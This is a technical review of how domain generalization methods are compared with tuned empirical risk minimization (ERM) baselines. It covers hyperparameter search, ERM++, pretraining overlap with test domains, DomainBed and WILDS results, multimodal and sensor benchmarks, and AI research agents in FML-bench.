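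Teterwak and colleagues picked the AugMix weights after comparing target accuracies, so their choice used target information even though they didn't train on target images. The advantage is probably modest because they compared only four candidates. A developer can avoid this by fixing the weights in advance or choosing them by source validation.

Augmentation randomly alters the training images but keeps their labels. DomainBed crops and resizes each photo, shifts its colors, sometimes flips it, and turns one photo in ten gray. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. A network trained on randomly recolored photos can rely less on color, so target accuracy should rise if color is what changes between domains.

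Augmentation can remove information that the task needs. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested methods for reducing accuracy gaps between groups of people. They left color changes out of their strongest augmentation because some of their data concerned skin type. Augmentation can also train the model on the artificial shift that a benchmark is meant to test, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not rotate the training images for their rotated digits.

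### Which settings to search

DomainBed searches four settings when it trains ERM on a ResNet-50:

| Setting | Default | Range of the random search |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 to about 0.0003 |
| Batch size (examples per source domain in each step) | 32 | 8 to about 45 |
| Weight decay (a pull of the weights toward zero) | 0 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Dropout (the share of features switched off at random in training) | 0 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |

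The first three are drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.00002 is as likely as one between 0.0001 and 0.0002. If the best value found for a setting lies at the edge of its range, the range was probably too narrow, and the developer should extend it for every method that shares the setting.

DomainBed and ERM++ both define ERM as minimizing the average loss over all examples. But each training batch contains equal numbers of examples from every source domain, so both actually minimize the unweighted mean of the domain losses.

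DomainBed always uses Adam as its optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer is worth tuning too. They trained ERM on seven image datasets under different conditions and concluded that pretrained weights, the optimizer and its learning rate mattered most. Batch size, weight decay and network depth had weaker or less consistent effects.

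No optimizer was best on every dataset. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the harder of the two backgrounds was 83.7% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), 84.2% with Adam, 86.3% with AdamW and 87.1% with Adagrad. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, overall accuracy varied by only about half a point, and SGD left the smallest gap between men and women. Batch size made almost no difference to accuracy on CelebA, but on FairFace, another set of face photos, accuracy fell from 67.8% with batches of 64 to 65.8% with batches of 1,024, a drop about as large as the spread between optimizers on that dataset. Batch size can be tuned late in a search, but leaving it out is risky.

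In their main comparison, Tan and colleagues searched only two optimizers, SGD and Adam, and ten of the 13 mitigation methods beat ERM on the harder Waterbirds background. Only two of them would have beaten ERM trained with Adagrad. That ranking would also be unfair, because the other methods might improve with Adagrad too. But it shows that one untried setting can produce most of the apparent wins over a baseline, even after an extensive search of the baseline's settings.

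Tan and colleagues report that, across all seven datasets, most mitigation methods did not reliably outperform tuned ERM. Their significance test adds little support because many real differences would go undetected. With ERM and 12 other methods ranked on seven datasets, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 6.9 places to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the largest possible difference is 12.

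### The number of trials

Trying more hyperparameter settings for one of two equally good methods can make that method look better. Suppose that target accuracy varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a researcher tries 20 random settings for a new method and 5 for ERM. The best result is expected to be 3.7 points above the mean for the new method and 2.3 points above it for ERM, so the unequal search alone gives the new method an average lead of 1.4 points.

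This calculation assumes that the scores are normally distributed, that the draws are independent, and that the researcher selects on the same measure that the paper reports. Usually the researcher selects on validation accuracy and reports target accuracy. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of target accuracy across settings, and $\rho$ its correlation with validation accuracy. If the two are jointly normal, the setting with the best validation score among $n$ has an expected target accuracy of

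$$\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,a_n,$$

where $a_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for $n=5$ and 1.87 for $n=20$. The lead shrinks in proportion to the correlation, so with $\rho=0.5$ it is 0.7 points. With $\rho=0$ the extra trials gain nothing. If the correlation is negative, as it can be when a misleading cue reverses in the target domain, a longer search makes the expected result worse.

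Scoring on new data doesn't fix an unequal search. Some settings really are better than others, so the lead would hold on a fresh set of target images, unlike the inflated scores that come from choosing among equally good models.

Additional trials help less once there are already many. Tan and colleagues allowed 100 to 200 trials for each pair of method and dataset, depending on the pair's complexity. Under the assumptions above, and with settings selected on the reported measure, 200 trials would beat 100 by about half a point. Their search used earlier results to choose later settings, so the formula applies only roughly.

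Methods tuned with the same number of trials may still use different amounts of computation. Teterwak and colleagues calculated that DiWA, which averages the weights of separately trained networks, took 15 times as much training computation as the least computationally demanding version of ERM++. Researchers can match the number of trials or the total computation, and should report both. If a rival method needs several networks to produce one model, they should at least give ERM the same computation for a longer search.

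### Training length, averaging and retraining

For each dataset, DomainBed trains every model for the same number of steps. Teterwak and colleagues found that source validation accuracy was often still rising when training stopped, so the baseline was undertrained. Their improved version of ERM, called ERM++, keeps DomainBed's default learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout, and changes the training procedure in six ways when the network is a ResNet-50.

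1. **Training length.** Training continues until validation accuracy stops improving. The learning rate then drops to a tenth, and training goes on. After the second drop the next plateau ends the run, or a cap at four times DomainBed's limit does.
2. **Full data.** A second run trains on the source training and validation data together, for the length and with the learning rates that the first run determined.
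3. **Starting weights.** The AugMix weights replace the standard ones.
4. **Parameter averaging.** The final model uses the average of the network's weights over nearly the whole run, not the weights at one checkpoint.
5. **Warm start.** For the first 500 steps only the new final layer learns. Its initial weights are random, and the large gradients that they cause could otherwise damage the pretrained features.
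6. **Batch normalization.** Some layers rescale their inputs using averages computed from data. DomainBed keeps the averages from pretraining, while ERM++ computes them from the current batch during training, which adds noise and may reduce overfitting.

Average accuracy over five datasets was 68.9%, compared with 64.2% for ERM. Teterwak and colleagues measured each component's contribution by removing it from the full recipe, and also by adding the components one after another:

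| Component | Loss when removed | Gain when added |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Starting weights | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Full data | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Batch normalization | 0.6 | Already in the first model |
| Training length | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Warm start | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Averaging clearly helps most. Its 3.0 points may be based on a misprinted score, since the five dataset accuracies without averaging have a mean of 63.9%, not the stated 65.9%. The means would match if the PACS score were 82.3% instead of the printed 72.3%. The gain from adding averaging does not depend on this number.

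The smaller contributions are uncertain. Teterwak and colleagues lost 5.0 points on DomainNet when they removed training on all the data from the full recipe, but gained only 0.4 points when they added it to a simpler one. The components may interact, for example because a longer run makes better use of more data. The removal experiments have no error bars, so a difference of 0.2 or 0.5 points could also be noise.

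Retraining on all the source data leaves no validation data for choosing a checkpoint in the second run, so the first run has to determine the number of steps. Some competing methods can't retrain this way. SWAD, for example, also averages weights, but it uses validation loss to decide which part of the run to average. Teterwak and colleagues therefore compared SWAD with a version of ERM++ that kept the validation data separate, and the scores were 68.0% and 67.7%.

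Specialized methods improved accuracy less over the stronger baseline. MIRO, which penalizes departures from the pretrained network's features, raised average accuracy by 1.7 points over ERM and by 0.5 points over ERM++. DiWA's gain fell from 3.8 to 0.4 points, although the second figure comes from a simplified version that averaged only three networks.

ERM++ did this without a broad hyperparameter search. Teterwak and colleagues say that tuning the learning rate, weight decay and other defaults could improve it further. A developer can combine the two by choosing settings with DomainBed's search and then training with ERM++'s procedure.

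### Repeating the search

The last step is to repeat the work, including the hyperparameter search, with new random choices, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did. If a researcher repeats only the final training run, every repeat uses the same lucky or unlucky hyperparameters.

In the example with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 draws varies by about 1 point from one search to the next. If two equally good methods get one search each, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Averaging three searches per method reduces this to about 0.9. Averaging over several target domains reduces it further, which is one reason to trust a benchmark average more than a win on one domain.

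### When an improved baseline is no longer plain ERM

ERM++ is still ERM in the sense that it minimizes the same average loss with no added penalty. But several of its components implicitly have effects that some specialized methods build in explicitly. Averaging the weights from early and late in training and using a warm start both keep the model closer to its pretrained starting point. MIRO uses a penalty for a similar purpose.

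Researchers don't agree on which techniques belong in the baseline. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) listed parameter averaging among the specialized methods and compared it with an ERM model that lacked it, although the same five authors had included it in their ERM++ baseline in 2023.

Augmentation can likewise count as part of the baseline or as a rival method. DomainBed's ERM includes several kinds of augmentation. Tan and colleagues gave their ERM only horizontal flips and tested RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations, as a rival. RandAugment raised the overall score on all seven datasets and was the most consistent method they tested. They also credit it with reducing disparities, but the accuracy gap between groups widened on five of the seven datasets, usually by less than a point. Accuracy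 tended to rise for both groups, but it often rose more for the group that was already ahead.

The name matters less than whether both sides get the component. Scores that Teterwak and colleagues collected from earlier work show why:

| | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging (SWAD) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 64.5 | 67.3 |

Averaging adds 2.7 or 2.8 points, and CORAL adds 0.3 or 0.4. A researcher who compared only CORAL plus averaging against ERM without averaging would report a lead of 3.1 points and could credit all of it to CORAL. Any component that works with both methods belongs in both. A row for plain tuned ERM still helps readers compare the results with older ones.

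### When pretraining has already covered the target

Starting every method from the same pretrained weights makes a comparison fair, but it may still not test generalization to a new domain, because pretraining may have covered the held-out domain. In that case, the test largely measures how well each method preserves what the network learned in pretraining.

This is a practical concern with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images to match pictures with text. CLIP can classify an image "zero-shot", without fine-tuning, by choosing the class name that matches it best. Its training data are not public, so Teterwak and colleagues, in their ERM++ paper, searched a similar public collection, LAION-400M, for copies of benchmark images. They checked 200 images from each dataset by hand and found copies of about 8% of those from Office-Home, 9% from PACS, 7.5% from DomainNet, and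 none from VLCS or TerraIncognita.

The benefit of CLIP's weights depended strongly on the dataset. On Office-Home, ERM++ scored 74.7% with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and 85.9% with CLIP's ViT-B, a larger network of a different design. On FMoW, a set of satellite images unlike most web photos, the scores were 48.1% and 48.2%, so the larger network alone evidently does not explain the gain on Office-Home. Factors other than overlap with the pretraining data also matter, since DINOv2, a ViT-B trained on 142 million curated images without labels, reached 54.8% on FMoW.

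Removing copies does not solve the problem, because other images of the same kind remain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained a classifier to separate natural photos from renditions such as drawings, and used it to build a set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. CLIP models trained only on the natural images did much worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings therefore came from training on drawings.

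In their 2025 study, Teterwak and colleagues asked how much domain generalization methods depend on what pretraining has already taught. They used a public version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the network's representation of each image matched its representation of the correct label, as the cosine similarity between the two. They discarded images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the image often contained the class name as text. Images above 0.21 formed DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") and the rest DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining"). Each method trained on the original source data, and only the test images were split. Average accuracies over five datasets were:

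| Method | All images | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Parameter averaging | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Reference model trained on all domains, including the target | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

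CLIPood fine-tunes CLIP while keeping its weights and outputs close to the original. Its accuracy is 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images than on the well-aligned ones. Some of this gap reflects harder images, since the reference model also loses 15.2 points despite having trained on the target domain. In most of the datasets, the labelled object tended to be small in poorly aligned images. The researchers also set the 0.21 threshold separating the two groups at the point where accuracy started to rise, so the choice of threshold accounts for part of the gap.

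CLIPood beats ERM by 13.6 points on the well-aligned images in DomainBed-IP and by 10.1 points on the poorly aligned images in DomainBed-OOP, so alignment explains only part of the specialized methods' lead. But the ERM baseline was weak. Fine-tuning CLIP with ERM made it 6 points worse, probably because the network lost useful pretrained features. Adding parameter averaging to ERM closes 8.1 points of CLIPood's 12.6-point lead on all images. Each method also used the settings recommended in its original paper instead of an equal hyperparameter search, so a well-tuned ERM might narrow the lead further.

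*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends either training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned without labels. With weights from labelled ImageNet photos, a linear probe (a new final layer on a frozen network) generalized better than full fine-tuning. This advantage disappeared with self-supervised weights, for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The paper treats this as evidence that labelled pretraining leaks information about the test. Self-supervised weights reduce that risk but do not remove it, because the network may still have learned from images of the target domain. Training from scratch avoids this problem, but in most real deployments developers use the best pretrained model they can get.

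A linear probe takes so little compute that any comparison can include one. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi et al., 2026) reports that a linear probe on CLIP averages 75.7% over five datasets, compared with 73.7% for MIRO. If a method scores below the probe, changing the pretrained features has hurt its performance more than it has helped.

Their own method clearly beats the probe on every network they tried, but it uses a second pretrained model, CLIP, even when the image network was pretrained only on ImageNet. The method trains the image network to match CLIP's representations of the class names. On DomainNet, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from the probe's 41.2% to 58.3%, while random vectors in place of CLIP's representations gave 36.4%. On Office-Home, the probe reached 68.4%, random vectors 76.6%, and CLIP's representations 79.0%. The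 training method therefore explains most of the gain on Office-Home, while the gain on DomainNet depends on information from CLIP that the baseline did not use.

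## What fair comparisons found in domain generalization

Before DomainBed, papers on domain generalization tested their methods on different datasets, with different networks and selection rules, so readers could not rank the methods from the published scores. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM and eight specialized methods with the same procedure. The first version of their study, from 2020, used seven image datasets. Each domain in a dataset served in turn as the hidden target, and a method's score on the dataset was its average over these targets.

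Three of the eight methods are CORAL, IRM and group DRO. MMD, DANN and C-DANN, like CORAL, train the network to produce similar features across domains. MMD measures the distance between distributions differently from CORAL. DANN trains a second network to tell the domains apart and trains the first to produce features that make the second fail, while C-DANN matches the features within each class. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, with the labels blended in the same proportion. MLDG is a meta-learning method that simulates the move to a new domain during training.

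Average accuracies over the seven datasets were:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
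| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

The largest lead over ERM in any column is MMD's 0.9 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, and it comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, MMD averages 68.4% and ERM 68.7%.

Under training-domain validation, all nine methods score within half a point of each other on each of the two handwritten-digit datasets, which pulls their seven-dataset averages together. Leaving out the digits changes the comparison little. On the remaining five datasets, CORAL averages 64.1%, Mixup 63.9% and ERM 63.8%.

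Results on single datasets vary more. MMD beat ERM by 2.1 points on TerraIncognita, Mixup by 1.5 on Office-Home and DANN by 1.3 on VLCS. But on DomainNet all three trailed ERM by 1.6 to 2.8 points, and group DRO trailed it by 7.5. A developer who knew in advance which method suits which dataset could gain a point or two, but the scores don't show how to predict that.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claimed that substantial gains over ERM on these datasets had proved hard to get, but they also wrote, "We do not claim that any of these algorithms cannot possibly improve upon ERM". They asked whether substantial gains are even possible on these datasets, since nobody knows the best accuracy a network can reach on cartoons after training only on other kinds of images.

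The version they published at ICLR in 2021 compares fourteen algorithms, and its scores differ from those above. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, reprint scores for four of that version's datasets (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita), which they credit to DomainBed and the methods' original papers. ERM averages 68.9% on these four, Mixup 69.5%, IRM 68.5% and group DRO 67.6%. The best older method they list, at 70.2%, is SagNet, which tries to make a network rely less on image style.

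ERM's average on the same four datasets was 69.45% in the first version, so the baseline changed by about half a point between two versions of one study. SagNet's lead over ERM is 1.3 points. Comparing ERM's score from one version with a rival's score from the other therefore adds an error of about half a point.

### Hospitals, satellite images and camera traps

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned how realistic their own datasets were, because someone who wants to classify cartoons would simply collect and label some. They suggested more realistic problems, such as medical images from different hospitals.

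WILDS, the collection that Koh and colleagues released in the same year, contains problems of this kind. One dataset asks whether a patch of tissue contains a tumor, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Another asks how people use the land in a satellite image, with test images from later years than the training images. A third is the camera-trap dataset. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO, and chose models using validation data from further domains that were absent from training:

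| Dataset | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from a new hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Satellite images from later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Photos from new camera sites | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |

Macro F1 accounts for both missed animals and false identifications, and weights every species equally. ERM came first on two of the three datasets, and CORAL led by 1.8 points on the third. The ranking on the hospital data is uncertain because each method's accuracy had a standard deviation of more than six points across random seeds.

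*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, a later study of intensive-care predictions, reached a similar result. Training on several hospitals' data reduced the loss of performance at a new hospital, but dedicated generalization methods brought no noticeable further gain. So ERM's strength is not limited to cartoons and sketches. However, the comparison covered only three specialized methods, all from 2019 or earlier.

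### Video, sound and motor vibrations

Newer methods have done better on data from several sensors. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built the MMDG-Bench benchmark for models that combine inputs such as video, audio and text. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of source and target domains to compare nine methods, including ERM. For each method and dataset, they tried the default hyperparameters and ten random alternatives, chose among them by training-domain validation, and averaged the chosen setting's results over three seeds.

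The abstract describes the gains over ERM as marginal. The tables are more favorable to the specialized methods than that. These are average accuracies on unseen domains, after training on the remaining ones:

| Task | ERM | Best method | Lead | Model trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen (video and audio) | 59.78 | MBCD, 64.87 | 5.09 | 71.05 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures (video and audio) | 68.93 | MOOSA, 70.95 | 2.02 | 92.81 |
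| Motor faults under new operating conditions (vibration and sound) | 69.90 | MOOSA, 78.23 | 8.33 | 99.87 |
| Sentiment in a new dataset (video, audio and text) | 65.63 | MOOSA, 66.60 | 0.97 | 75.22 |

Leads of 8 and 5 points are more than marginal. In the kitchen task, MBCD closes almost half of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the target domain. The table somewhat overstates the leads, because each belongs to the best of eight methods, picked by its target score. If all eight were only as good as ERM and their scores varied with a standard deviation of one point, the best would still lead by about 1.4 points on average. Luck in picking the best method could easily explain the sentiment result, but it could explain the motor result only if the scores were far noisier.

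The specialized methods beat ERM in most settings, which is better evidence for them than the size of the largest lead. Dong and colleagues tested eight of these methods on the two action datasets, using four combinations of video, audio and optical flow (the apparent motion between frames) on each. In these eight settings, the specialized method had a higher average than ERM in 60 of 64 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same videos, but if the methods were no better than ERM, they would probably have lost more than four. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT beat ERM in all eight settings and also on motor faults and sentiment.

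Dong and colleagues are right that no method is best everywhere. MBCD comes first on kitchen video and audio, but last of the nine on motor faults and eighth on sentiment, where it trails ERM by 3.3 points. A developer choosing a method for motors could not rely on MBCD's kitchen results. MOOSA would have been the safer choice, though its lead over ERM varied from 1 to 8 points.

The results may differ from DomainBed's partly because ERM has an extra weakness when a model takes in several kinds of data. One input can dominate training, so the network learns little from the others. Several of the methods address this. MOOSA, for example, adds practice tasks in which the network predicts the features of one input from those of another, and it balances the inputs' influence. CMRF tries to stop the inputs from competing during training. Such changes might raise accuracy even without any shift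 between domains. If so, the methods are still useful, but part of their gain comes from combining the inputs better.

### Training objectives and everything around them

DomainBed mostly varies the training method and holds the rest fixed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* also varies the initial weights and the network architecture. Its models identify activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The study tests 260 combinations of 13 training objectives, five ways of setting the initial weights and four versions of the architecture, each on four networks and ten held-out targets (six datasets and four positions on the body). With several hyperparameter settings and three seeds each, this came to 410,400 training runs.

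Changing only the objective did not help. On new datasets, none of the 12 alternatives beat ERM significantly, and several did significantly worse. On new body positions, none differed significantly from ERM. ERM++ did best on new datasets, but its gain of 0.8 points could be due to chance, and it minimizes the same loss as ERM.

Other changes raised accuracy more. DDG, an architectural change that adapts the network's filters to each input, raised accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points. TF-C, a form of pretraining without labels, raised accuracy on new positions by 1.9 points when the network learned from the source domains. Both gains were statistically significant.

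Combining changes gave the largest improvements. ERM++ with DDG scored 70.5% on new datasets, 2.9 points above plain ERM. On new positions, the best combination added another kind of label-free pretraining and scored 52.5%, 4.9 points above plain ERM. Both combinations keep the ordinary classification loss, so these gains are not evidence for penalties such as CORAL's.

Testing changes one at a time can also be misleading. On new positions, ERM++ lowered the accuracy of one small convolutional network by 0.5 points and DDG lowered it by 0.2, but together they raised it by 5.3 points. A study that tested each change alone would have rejected both. Some changes that help alone also interfere with each other when combined.

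There are two reasons to discount these gains. First, the study ranks the combinations by target accuracy, and even if all 260 were equally good, the top one would score about 2.8 standard deviations above the average by chance. Second, about 2.4 of the 2.9 points gained on new datasets came from one network, IMU-Transformer, which rose from 63.0% to 72.5%. The other three networks gained about 0.7 points on average. Plain ERM on the best of the four networks, ResNet-SE-5, already scored 70.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from improving a weak network, and a developer could have had a similar benefit by choosing a better one.

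### A loss that came from the training code

A fair comparison can also mislead in ERM's favor. Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, tested a method that their code calls HyperDG. During training, it divides the features $h$ of an image from source domain $i$ by a learned number:

$$z=\frac{h}{\sqrt{c_i}},\qquad c_i>0.$$

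Extra loss terms pull the domains' average scaled features together and keep the numbers $c_i$ close to each other. The model predicts from the unscaled features. The method draws on hyperbolic geometry, in which space is curved, and each $c_i$ represents the curvature suited to one domain. Gupta and Sethi stress that the features themselves remain ordinary, so their test does not apply to methods that compute in curved space.

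They ran six versions of the training procedure on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, with four targets per dataset and four seeds, for 384 runs. All versions used a ResNet-50 with the same pretrained weights and learning rate, and source validation chose the checkpoint. There was no hyperparameter search. Three of the six versions tell most of the story:

| | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
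|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.88 | 77.19 | 70.21 | 47.13 | 70.10 |
| HyperDG | 84.87 | 76.42 | 68.52 | 44.17 | 68.50 |
| HyperDG's code with its ideas switched off | 84.22 | 75.38 | 70.05 | 44.14 | 68.45 |

HyperDG scored 1.61 points below ERM on average and trailed it on all four datasets. Gupta and Sethi report this difference as not significant, with a p-value of 0.125, or 0.25 after correcting for two tests. But their test computes how often randomly assigning signs to the four dataset differences would produce an average at least this far from zero. Two of the 16 possible sign patterns, all losses and all wins, are always this extreme, so the p-value could not have been lower than 2/16, or 0.125. The test therefore could not have shown any method to be significantly worse than ERM, however large the difference. Settling the question would require a test with more datasets.

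The third row matters more than the p-value because it isolates the effect of the training code. In this version the scaling numbers stay fixed and equal, and all the extra loss terms have a weight of zero, yet it still scores 1.66 points below ERM. HyperDG's code passes each domain through the network separately, then passes all of them through again after each step to record training accuracy. Both passes update the running averages in the batch normalization layers, so these layers get six updates per step, compared with one for ERM. The code also limits the size of the gradients and multiplies the features by a constant of about 1.2. Gupta and Sethi did not test these differences one by one, so it is unclear which of them causes the gap.

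Compared with a baseline run in its own code, HyperDG gains a negligible 0.05 points. It helps a little on PACS and VLCS and hurts on Office-Home. The feature scaling therefore seems neither to help nor to hurt overall here, although the direct comparison with ERM makes it look harmful. The same kind of difference in code could just as easily make a method look better than ERM when it isn't. A penalty method should therefore also be compared with a baseline that uses the method's own code with the penalty set to zero.

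Gupta and Sethi did this for a narrower question, whether each source domain needs its own scaling number or all can share one. Using separate numbers lowered average accuracy by 0.13 points. They ran an equivalence test, which Zaveri's study of selection rules lacked, with a margin of one point in either direction. The result supports the conclusion that the choice makes no practical difference on average. They set the margin after seeing earlier results, but before the runs with a shared number were complete.

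### GENIE and its borrowed baseline

Papers still report clear gains under DomainBed's protocol. Cho and colleagues present GENIE, an optimizer that replaces Adam. It starts from the ratio between how much one training step lowers the loss on new data and how much it lowers the loss on the training data. A few parameters with large gradients can dominate that ratio, so GENIE rescales the update of each parameter $j$ by

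$$p_j=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]}\left(r_j+\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $g_j$ is the parameter's gradient, $n$ the number of examples and $r_j$ the squared average gradient divided by its variance across examples. The first factor cancels the advantage of parameters with large gradients. The second favors parameters whose gradients agree from one example to the next. GENIE also adds noise and skips some updates at random.

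With a ResNet-50 and training-domain validation, GENIE averaged 66.9% over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, while ERM trained with Adam averaged 63.3%. Cho and colleagues describe this 3.6-percentage-point difference as an improvement of 5.69%, which is the relative gain.

Cho and colleagues did not run that baseline themselves. They took the scores for Adam and the eight other rival optimizers from a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced one of the rivals. They state that the protocol was the same, but the two sets of scores still differ in code, machines and random choices, as well as in the optimizer.

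The GENIE paper's own runs suggest how much borrowing a baseline figure can matter. In a separate comparison of training times, Adam scored 63.6% on Office-Home after the usual 5,000 steps. The borrowed figure is 67.6%, and DomainBed's first version has 67.5%. The paper's two baselines have the same name but differ by 4 points, which is more than GENIE's average lead. In the same comparison, GENIE beat Adam on PACS by 4.2 points after 5,000 steps but by only 1.0 after 10,000, so part of the lead there may be faster training.

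Another of their experiments, which trains on a single source domain, includes a baseline that plainly failed. RSC, a method that suppresses the features a network relies on most, scored 2.1% on Office-Home with Adam, barely better than guessing, and 54.4% with GENIE. The network trained with Adam learned almost nothing, so the 52-point gap is weak evidence for GENIE. Any tuning of RSC's learning rate should have caught the problem.

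The main result still holds against plain ERM. The first version of DomainBed reports an average of 63.8% for ERM on the same five datasets, which would put GENIE 3.1 points ahead. TerraIncognita contributes most to the lead. GENIE scores 52.0% on it, compared with 44.4% for the borrowed baseline and about 47% for ERM in both DomainBed's first version and Gupta and Sethi's study.

Among stronger baselines, ERM with SWAD's weight averaging also reaches 66.9%, and ERM++ reaches 68.9%. ERM++ would still reach about 67.6% without its better starting weights. GENIE might add to these improvements, since a developer could average the weights of a network trained with it, but Cho and colleagues did not test that combination. GENIE also minimizes the ordinary loss on pooled data, without domain labels, so it could reasonably count as one more optimizer to try when tuning ERM. Its success would then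 be a reason to include the choice of optimizer in that tuning.

### AI agents that start from ERM

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six AI research agents the code for an established baseline in each of 18 tasks and asked them to improve it. For 100 steps, each agent proposed a change, ran the experiment and used the result to decide what to try next. All six used the language model GPT-5.4. Two of the tasks start from DomainBed's ERM, one on Colored MNIST and one on Office-Home.

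On Colored MNIST, ERM scored 28.7% on the hidden domain. Averaged over three runs, the agents' gains ranged from 6.7 to 24.5 points. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, gained the least. The AI Scientist v2, which explores several lines of work in parallel, gained the most, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. The best single run, by OpenEvolve, added 45.4 points. On Office-Home, the average gains were only 0.5 to 1.4 points. These averages slightly overstate the gains, because a run that ended below the baseline counts as a gain of zero.

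The agents saw only validation scores. The benchmark's software chose the version of the code with the best validation score and tested it once on held-out data. Zou and colleagues do not specify which domains the validation data came from, and the meaning of the Colored MNIST result depends on this. The best run reached about 74%, almost exactly what a classifier achieves if it ignores color and recognizes digits by shape. Selection on images from the two usual source domains would have favored a classifier that relies on color, so the validation data probably included images on which color is a misleading cue. If so, the agents' gains are closer to an oracle result than to anything a developer could get from source data.

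The Office-Home result is also hard to interpret because its starting score probably doesn't measure the same thing as ERM's accuracy on unseen domains in DomainBed's first version. The starting score was 86.3%, almost 19 points higher, although both figures came from a ResNet-50.

In both tasks, each agent also had 100 steps to improve its method, while ERM got no such tuning. Most of the agents' edits changed the loss, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the sampling of examples, and a developer would tune several of these for ERM too. To separate new methods from ordinary tuning, the benchmark would need a seventh agent that gets the same 100 steps but can change only ERM's hyperparameters.

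## When specialized methods win, and why standard training is hard to beat

The research agents in FML-bench raised accuracy by up to 45 points on Colored MNIST but by only about a point on Office-Home. The target images in Office-Home look different from the training images, for example because they are drawings instead of photos. In Colored MNIST, they look like the training images, but each color goes with the opposite label. Most of the large gains over ERM come from problems like Colored MNIST, where a misleading correlation changes.

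### Changes in appearance and changes in correlation

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes diversity shift, a change in how inputs look, from correlation shift, a change in how a feature relates to the label. The distinction is still used, for example in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of how additive models generalize.

To define the two, let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, such as color or background, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in the target domain. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two domains, and $\mathcal T$ the set of values that occur in both. Then

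$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the digits are red and half green in both domains, and color agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the target. No new color appears, so the diversity shift is 0. The correlation shift is 0.8, because the probability of each label given each color changes by 0.8. If every target digit were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

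In practice, the developer doesn't have $z$, so Ye and colleagues train a network to distinguish training examples from target examples and use the features it learns instead. For cases much like the two above, their estimates were 0.67 and 0.93. The procedure needs labelled target data, so it helps explain a benchmark result, but a developer can't use it to choose a method for an unseen domain.

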